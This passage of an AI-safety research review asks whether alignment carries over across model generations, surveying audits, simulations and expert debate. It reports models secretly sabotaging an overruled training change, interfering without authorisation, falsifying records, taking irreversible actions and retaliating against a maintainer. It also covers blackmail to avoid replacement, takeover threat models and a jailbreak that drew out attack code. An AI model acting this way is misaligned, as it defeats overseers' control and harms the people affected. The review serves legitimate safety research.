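*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should still prefer it when the outcome gets better. After several checks, they kept 100 ladders and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved.

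On average, 59.5% of the comparisons passed. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model did best, and letting a model reason first generally helped more than making it larger.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test does not isolate the effect of size either. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which may itself make the small models more consistent.

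The test also counts a single small dip among the seven versions as a failure, even though a steadily rising curve fitted most models' answers very well. A flat line passes because it never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices changed little as the outcomes improved, so some of its apparent coherence may just be indifference between the outcomes.

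The models were inconsistent mainly on certain subjects. With reasoning on, they passed 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the human writing they learned from.

Other work questions whether a model has only one preference ranking. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing a model's supposed deployment setting shifted its preferences far more than rewording the question or reordering the options did. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a single model's choices as a mixture of several rankings.

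A model whose answers vary may still have stable values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 150,000 queries each, based on social-science surveys. Individual answers varied between runs, but they stayed around a centre that was hard to move. Closed commercial models clustered more tightly than open ones.

A stable preference may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models, as a reward for better work, outcomes the models had ranked highly. They concluded that coherent choices between options are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model in other settings.

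The best reply comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Avoiding honest answers is a value error that affects conduct, and a user might never notice it.

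Together, these studies suggest that capable models have preferences, but that those preferences depend heavily on context. This weakens the view that a model has a single goal it defends everywhere. The danger remains, though, because a model could have a consistent bad preference only when it builds its successor.

### Systematic errors and random mistakes

Suppose two AI graders each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. The first errs at random, so asking it 11 times and taking the majority verdict cuts its errors to about 1%. The second always favours flattery in the same 20% of cases, so asking it again doesn't help. A successor trained on many of the first grader's marks will mostly learn the right lesson, but the second grader's marks will teach it to flatter.

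In terms of the earlier equation, the second grader has a value error (e) that it can pass on. Random mistakes mostly add new error each round (b) or make repair less reliable (r). They can still ruin a chain if new error comes in faster than repair removes it. But they give a system no aim to protect, so they do not support the argument that agents protect their flaws.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias, the part that recurs across attempts at the same task, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They generally gave a model each task at least 30 times. Their main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance.

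The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random, so task difficulty does not fully explain the pattern. Building a successor takes a long time and many actions, so this evidence suggests that failures in that work would include many one-off mistakes.

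#### What size changes

Hägele and colleagues tested open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights and sorted general-knowledge questions by how much reasoning they needed. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

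The researchers also trained their own models of several sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. This is the cleanest test of the effect of size because the task and the training data stayed the same. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models got better at identifying the target faster than they got better at reaching it reliably over many steps.

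That mildly supports the wide-basin view, but a rising share of random error is easy to misread. If bias falls from 0.15 to 0.02 while variance falls from 0.15 to 0.08, the random share rises from 50% to 80% even though both kinds of error have shrunk. For succession, the absolute fall in bias matters more than the rise in the random share.

Random error is also easier to reduce than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change. They warn that averaging often fails for agents, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

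The study's largest limitation is that all the main tasks had a known correct answer. Hägele and colleagues distinguish between a model failing to meet its training objective and the objective differing from what the developers wanted. They worry that the second kind of error would dominate in very capable models with badly specified objectives, because other errors would shrink towards zero. Gillen's worry is closer to the second kind. The study therefore supports the wide-basin view for mistakes in pursuing a well-defined goal, but provides little evidence about cases where training rewards the wrong goal.

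Larger models can also absorb more from bad training. In the self-distillation experiments, larger Qwen3 models lost more of their refusals. Size doesn't have a consistent effect across all these results. Larger models seem to understand a clear target better, but they may also be more sensitive to a subtle push away from it.

### Violation rates across generations

The clearest evidence of improvement between generations comes from *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 ICML paper. It checked models against Anthropic's constitution, which it broke into 205 testable rules, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which it broke into 197.

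The constitution researchers tested most rules with Petri, the auditing tool described earlier. Petri's auditor model normally plays out a scenario over many turns and can go back to try another approach if the first fails (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026). The researchers added a second search for failures that appear in a single exchange, and they checked flagged transcripts against the relevant document.

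| Model | Violations of Anthropic's constitution | Violations of OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% | 6.1% |

The drop in violations from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 is much too large to be chance. Sonnet 4 had 30 violations in 200 transcripts and Sonnet 4.6 had 4 in 205, with 95% confidence intervals of about 11% to 21% and 1% to 5%. Smaller differences, such as the one between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, could easily be noise. The severity of the worst OpenAI failure also fell, from 10 out of 10 for GPT-5 to 7 for GPT-5.2.

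GPT-5.2's result on the Model Spec came from the medium reasoning setting. At the low setting, its rate was 7.1%. The difference is only seven transcripts, so chance may explain some of it, but it is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. A comparison of generations therefore also needs to hold the reasoning setting fixed.

#### Where the improvement came from

GPT-5.2 followed OpenAI's rules well but broke Anthropic's rules as often as Sonnet 4 did. The improvement is therefore at least partly specific to each developer's own document. It counts as alignment in the sense used here, but it is not a general improvement in conduct. Some of the apparent violations reflect disagreements between the two companies about what a model should do.

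The older models faced a further disadvantage. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so it could not have trained the model on the finished text of *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which is dated January 2026. Sonnet 4.5 apparently had no special constitution training either, yet its violation rate was half of Sonnet 4's. Ordinary improvements in training may explain much of the fall in violation rates.

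Anthropic has since described training Claude on documents about its constitution, good answers to difficult questions and varied reinforcement-learning tasks. Each method reduced misalignment in test scenarios that differed from the training. People chose and refined these methods, so the falling misalignment rates mostly measure how well developers repair their models. They are weaker evidence that a flawed model would repair its successor without human help.

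The newest Claude models in the audit no longer gave way on an ethical boundary when a user kept pushing, and no longer wrote attack code when a user called it training material. The remaining failures often involved conflicting rules. For example, Claude should be honest about being an AI, but it should also follow a business customer's instruction to play a human character. Other failures, across both companies' models, involved invented statistics and irreversible actions by agents. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 could not reach its supervisors for about three minutes and cut off 2,400 clients to stop what it took for an attack but was a routine nightly backup.

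This pattern fits a wide basin for errors where the developers' intention is clear. A model that understands the document better still has nothing definite to converge on where that intention is unclear.

A smaller test by Letta, a company that makes software for AI agents, gives some support to the overall trend. Letta tested models from several developers on 17 rules from its own constitution, six times per rule. Newer models generally followed the rules better, but GPT-5.5 violated them more often than GPT-5.4. This is a vendor's own test with few runs, so the exception shows only that improvement between releases isn't guaranteed.

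### Did good scores predict conduct?

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest available tests of how an AI behaves while building a successor. In a simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a change to a model's training because it would remove the model's ability to report on itself. The people in charge overruled the objection, and Gemini secretly disabled the change.

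Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid theirs in 200 runs, but many blocked or altered the training and then told the team. Three of the Claude models were also in the constitution audit.

| Model | Constitution violations | Unauthorised interference |
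|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not in the audit | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not in the audit | 5 of 20 |

A low violation rate in the audit did not predict restraint in these runs. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate but overrode its supervisors in more than half of the runs. The later Opus models interfered much less, and the rise from 2 to 5 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance.

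The comparison has serious limits. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they refined this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against using the results to rank models, since the models that did well might have failed in another version of the scenario. The scenario also provides a sympathetic motive for interfering, and people can reverse a disclosed change.

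Even so, the result bears directly on the dispute, because the models deliberately acted on a value of their own to influence what another model would become, after people with authority had decided otherwise. Supporters of the wide-basin view can point out that nearly all of the models were open about it. On the knife-edge view, this openness is only partly reassuring, because a model that overrides correction for a good reason could also do so for a mistaken one.

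Behavior was less consistent in other simulations. In one, the founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 to help close it. GPT-5.5 sent investors a notice with a misleading payment figure and removed the record of a $35,000 transfer to the founder, but refused to falsify the board minutes. In another run of the same scenario, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. These differences look more like the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured than the pursuit of a fixed aim, but some of the one-off mistakes would have been costly and hard to undo.

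Similar conduct has occurred outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a public programming library, rejected code from an autonomous agent built with the OpenClaw software. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The incident shows that an agent can retaliate against a person who blocks it, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar rejections agents have accepted.

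### Why the trends are hard to read

Developers improve their models partly by fixing failures that earlier tests exposed, so an old test becomes easier for each new model. Auditors respond by searching for new failures, which can make the new models look worse. For example, Anthropic reported substantial progress on its earlier blackmail scenarios, and Lynch and colleagues then looked for different ones. A model whose values have not changed could therefore fail less often on the old test and still show a list of failures on the new one.

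A new model's pretraining data may also include descriptions of a published test. Anthropic's researchers reduced this problem in their training experiments by mostly using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before the company described the blackmail scenarios.

The constitution audit has a related weakness. It used Claude Opus 4.5 as the auditor for Anthropic's rules and the older Sonnet 4.5 for most tests of OpenAI's, so the two columns of results are not comparable. The trend within each column may also be too favourable, since an auditor of fixed ability may find fewer violations in a more capable model because that model is harder to trap. The researchers could not separate the effect of training on the documents from the effects of better training in general or of models behaving well because they recognised a test.

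Outside audits and developers' own reports can each miss failures that the other finds, so neither is enough by itself. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, gave a 100% refusal rate on 150 malicious coding requests, but the outside audit still obtained about 600 lines of attack code by building up a story over several turns. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, in turn, described a serious breach of a kind that the audit had missed.

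Incident counts can also mislead when newer models are given harder work. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it fails about 10% of ten-step tasks. If its successor is half as likely to go wrong at each step but is given 100-step tasks, it fails about 39% of them. Over the same number of tasks, the count would rise about fourfold even though the model had improved.

#### What would favour each view

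A better comparison would give every generation the same unpublished scenarios, with equal task lengths and reasoning settings, and run each scenario many times. Repetition matters because a 5% violation rate can come from a model that always fails the same 5 scenarios out of 100 or from one that fails each scenario once in 20 attempts on average. The constitution audit ran about one transcript per rule, so its results cannot distinguish the two.

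On the wide-basin view, the number of scenarios in which a model reliably fails should fall with each generation. It should fall even for types of scenario that developers have not trained on, and for failures that the model defends when someone questions it. On the knife-edge view, random failures may become rarer, but a core of reliable failures should remain or grow whenever the tests move to new situations.

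The earlier test, which plants the same flaw in models of several sizes, would isolate the effect of size if researchers also trained every model on identical data. If larger models proved harder to repair while released generations continued to improve, developers' work would be more than offsetting the effect of size. A laboratory in that position could not safely hand the repair work to its models, however good their scores were.

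## Expert judgement: how far present results carry over to stronger systems

Every measurement so far comes from a system that its developers could correct or switch off. A system able to escape correction would face different incentives, so it might behave differently even with the same values. No experiment has tested the effect of this change, so estimates of its size rest on expert judgement.

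### The objection from a change of regime

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this objection central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone and people can survive its failures and learn from them, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that developers have to align AI Before and rely on that alignment After, without being able to test it under the conditions that matter.

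In their example, someone wants to make a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. A trial as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job. An AI that correctly sees no chance of getting away with a takeover is in the same position.

Developers could try to fool a weaker AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, and train it to decline. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one that matters, and that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Reading the AI's internal states does not solve the problem either, because researchers would need a theory of how those states change once the options are real, and they could not test that theory beforehand. This is harder still for successor systems, whose internals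 will probably differ from those of the systems researchers studied.

Soares held to this view through 2026, when models escaped test environments and attacked real systems. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he said today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

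### The reply from continuity

Critics of the book answer that capability rises in steps and that developers can test each step. The reviewer Clara Collier argued that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, gives people more than one chance. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes and disputes this argument.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects that if alignment fails, people will first see failures of growing size and will have missed many chances to get it right, rather than one. In the comments on his *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he describes a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last, holding real jobs with real consequences, first as interns, then as managers, perhaps later as mayors. For alignment to fail without earlier visible failures, all of these systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other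 tasks, which Barak finds very unlikely.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, bases his judgement on what happened during 2025. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls that heavy reinforcement learning made him nervous early that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception. But automated audits then improved. In September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the models released in May, and in November Opus 4.5 did better still. Simple additions to the training data cut agentic misalignment, such as blackmail to avoid being replaced, to almost nothing.

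Leike also considered whether the models had merely learned to recognise the audits. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of evaluation, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, misalignment should have risen as awareness fell, although other training may have offset the rise. Opus 4.5 interfered without authorisation in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, so the near-zero rate did not carry over to every new test.

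Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that present models may be too weak to take over, but are also too weak to hide scheming in their written reasoning. He says nobody has seen them plan a takeover there, and he sees no reason for such plans to appear suddenly in later models. He believes that models learn what is good from pretraining and that further training quickly moves them into a basin of alignment, so each model can help align the next.

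His evidence includes a simulated trading agent that broke the law under pressure from its managers. The rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the agent's instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it, which suggests that the model had been guessing what the managers wanted. This is fair evidence that present models are not waiting for a chance to misbehave. It is weaker evidence about what future training will produce. It also relies on reading the models' reasoning, and models probably recognise tests more often than their written reasoning shows.

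#### Steady progress, sudden change in conduct

A commenter on Barak's post showed how an AI's conduct could change suddenly even if its capability grows steadily. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once the chance reaches 23%. Its developers see 22 days of good conduct. If they can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will try on day 18. They learn sooner that it would attempt a takeover, but they run an 18% risk of losing control.

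Barak answers that many copies of an AI will be running at several companies, so people might detect some of them even if all of them judge their prospects correctly. If 1,000 copies tried to escape and each had an independent 0.1% chance of being caught, people would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But copies with the same weights may all use the same method. If monitors therefore catch either all of them or none, the chance of catching any could be close to 0.1%.

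A commenter who co-wrote a paper on scheming with Barak disagreed with him about what failure would look like. The commenter expects it to look like progress, with observed misbehaviour falling to zero because models are getting better at recognising tests and companies have commercial reasons to train away whatever misbehaviour they observe without fixing its cause.

### Hubinger's middle position

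Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks the good results are real but come from the easier problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he writes that he would probably trust the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those of a typical person, though he finds it a close call. He remains very worried about later systems.

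Hubinger uses a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that compares possible levels of difficulty to familiar problems:

- **Trivial or steam engine:** developers can find misbehaviour by testing and train it away, much as early engineers improved steam engines by trial and error.
- **Apollo:** success is possible but takes the care and understanding that the Moon landings did.
- **P vs NP:** alignment resembles a famous open problem in mathematics that nobody knows how to solve.

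He expects developers to succeed if alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine. He thinks they have little evidence to rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme, but he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs NP.

Present results may not carry over to stronger systems, for two reasons. First, people can still read and check what models do, and nobody has yet had to oversee a system smarter than its overseers. Second, a model may behave well for the wrong reasons. Hubinger distinguishes three ways this could happen and put odds on each in early 2024.

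| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a coherent misaligned model | 5–10% | Down to 1–5%, because larger models have not shown it |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad persona | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long real-world tasks rewards power-seeking | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

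The last row covers jobs such as running a company, where money and influence help with almost any goal. Enough training on such jobs could produce an agent with long-term aims of its own. That agent would have a reason to act aligned during training, and if it did, training that rewards only results would not change its aims.

His account suggests that the evidence would favour the steam engine on the chart if developers trained models heavily on long tasks and auditors whose tools reliably find planted aims found no others. It would favour Apollo if models were misaligned and only an inspection of their internals could expose this. The outlook would be worse still if developers could detect misalignment but could remove it only by training against the detector, which might teach the model to evade detection.

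#### An earlier point of no return

In an exchange with Garriga-Alonso, Hubinger argued that a misaligned model can be an existential threat even if it cannot take over the world itself. If it helps design its successor and can secretly align the successor to itself, it can leave the takeover to a more capable system.

This puts the critical change earlier than Soares and Yudkowsky do, at a point that developers might easily miss. But it also makes the change easier to study, because researchers can already give models real opportunities to influence another model's training and don't need to fake a weapon or an escape route.

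Barak doubts that a model would identify with later generations and wait for them to act, though he says affinity between generations needs study. Hao and Ho's experiment gives a small reason for caution about that doubt, since a little training made models much more likely to choose a successor that continued them, at least in answers to questions.

### Whether an automated researcher avoids the problem

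Leike says developers do not have to align superintelligence themselves. They need only a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust more than themselves to do it. People could still read and understand such a model's work. If people could eventually have solved the rest of the problem, so could the model.

Joe Carlsmith, who works on Claude's constitution at Anthropic, has also argued that automating alignment research will be crucial, as Transformer reports. He does not think automation removes the testing problem. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he writes that developers need an AI to turn down chances to go rogue, but cannot safely test for this directly. He lists factors that make the problem worse, including inaccurate evaluation, limited data access, AIs that work against their examiners, and the opacity of AI thinking.

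He is hopeful about experiments on behaviour and methods for seeing inside a model. Experiments could become especially powerful once AI does much of the work. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses the worry that the AIs doing this work will themselves be too alien to be safe. Their motives might be a mix of strange drives that score well in training but lead to disaster on unfamiliar inputs.

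Hubinger supports the plan but warns that aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of the hard problems first, and that a race between companies may leave it too little time. Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where success is difficult to measure, and he counts automated alignment research as one of them. He hopes to rely on the parts of the research that people can score.

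### Changes of mind and what they are worth

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he finds present models more aligned than he had expected and is optimistic about using weaker aligned models to oversee stronger ones. Garriga-Alonso had left his safety job the month before because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Both men drew on how present models behave, evidence that Soares and Yudkowsky discount.

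Others see the same improvement but are less reassured. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as more aligned, but not by enough to match the rising stakes. Paul Christiano, who made the original basin argument, expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, November 2026).

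*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) reports the only survey result that bears on how far present results carry over. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median chance given to "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction" was 5%, and 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot. The difference may arise because thinking about the question raises people's estimates, or because worried people think about it more. The survey is older than nearly all the experiments described here, and it included no question about whether alignment carries over to stronger systems.

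| Source of estimate | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Above 50% | Humanity has less than ten years left |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | 7% | Existential risk from misalignment, given international coordination and heavy investment in safety |
| Dalrymple | 5–8% | Human extinction from AI, with no further progress on alignment |
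| Surveyed researchers | 5% (median) | Extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction |

These figures answer different questions, so the gaps between them are a poor measure of disagreement. The optimists have mostly read the same few audits, so their agreement adds little evidence. Leike and Hubinger work for a company that sells AI models, which gives them an interest in optimism, while Garriga-Alonso points out that people who work on a problem gain from making it look bigger.

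Expert opinion is more useful for showing what both camps accept. Leike and Hubinger are encouraged by how present models behave, and Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger models have worked better than he expected. All three still expect serious difficulties with systems far more capable than people. Nobody has tested present methods on such a system, and a survey of experts can't substitute for that test.

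### What each side said would count against it

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* discusses a complaint from Mechanize, a company with a commercial stake in AI progress, that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. Barak put a fairer version of the complaint to Yudkowsky and to a commenter who had quoted the book's online supplement, asking whether any evidence from current AIs would change their expectations.

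One sceptical commenter said their overall view would probably stay the same even if models had near-zero failure rates on every safety test within their abilities, or if researchers could fully explain the workings of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Soares and Yudkowsky ask for understanding. They allow that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with space probes, when they have strong predictive theories, but no record of good conduct could meet that condition.

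But they have to treat present conduct as at least somewhat informative. If bad conduct in current models supports a theory, good conduct has to count against it at least a little. Soares reads the 2026 incidents as signs of the problem he describes, so a year without such incidents should have lowered his estimate.

Garriga-Alonso was more specific. He listed several findings that would be bad news for his view:

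- Aligning each generation takes people more effort, even where they can still check the result.
- Values drift further apart from one generation to the next.
- A model that seems aligned produces false safety research, and neither its written reasoning nor its internal states give it away.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden sabotage of a simulated training project comes close to the last of these, depending on how plainly its reasoning showed the plan. The past year's incidents fit Barak's prediction that failures will be visible before any catastrophe, but they weaken the hope that developers are keeping up.

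### Measurements that keep some force

The objection limits how much good results can prove, however many there are. In the earlier test, a good result was 60% likely on the wide-basin view and 10% likely on the knife-edge view, which gave a Bayes factor of 6. Suppose that, if the knife-edge view is true, there is an even chance that the flaw stays completely hidden until a system can escape correction. A good result is then 35% likely on the knife-edge view (half of 10% plus half of 60%), and the Bayes factor falls to 1.7.

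More tests of this kind help very little. Their combined factor can never exceed 2, so someone who started at even odds would never pass 67%. If the chance of a completely hidden flaw were only 10%, the limit would be a factor of 10, or 91%. Measurements that lower this chance are therefore more useful than further good scores.

Blind audits could reduce doubt about whether present results carry over to stronger systems. One team would plant aims in some models and not in others, and another team would search for them with tools that inspect the models' internals. Hubinger argues that more capable models get better at acting aligned in tests, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about it. Repeating the audit with each generation of models would show whether detection keeps pace with capability. A high success rate would still leave some doubt, since aims that arise in training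 may be harder to find than planted ones.

Researchers could also give a model real but harmless chances to influence a successor against instructions, and measure whether it interferes more often when it is less likely to be caught. If it does, good conduct under close supervision is a poor guide to later conduct. An unchanged rate would be mildly reassuring, though Soares and Yudkowsky could say that the stakes were too small to tempt the model.

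Bad results in present systems are nearly as strong as evidence about stronger ones. If a planted aim survives retraining while people are watching closely and can reject the model, there is little reason to expect retraining to remove such an aim when people can no longer do either.

Predictions made in advance come closest to what Soares and Yudkowsky ask for. Before each release, researchers would write down how the new model will behave when it gains a new tool or permission, and why. Repeated misses would show that their theory cannot yet be relied on for a larger change. A long run of successes would be valuable evidence, but Soares and Yudkowsky warn that a theory can pass many tests and still fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in many fields but would fail for a spacecraft near the speed of light. One of the few early hints of this failure was a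 small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Researchers should therefore publish small misses as carefully as successes.
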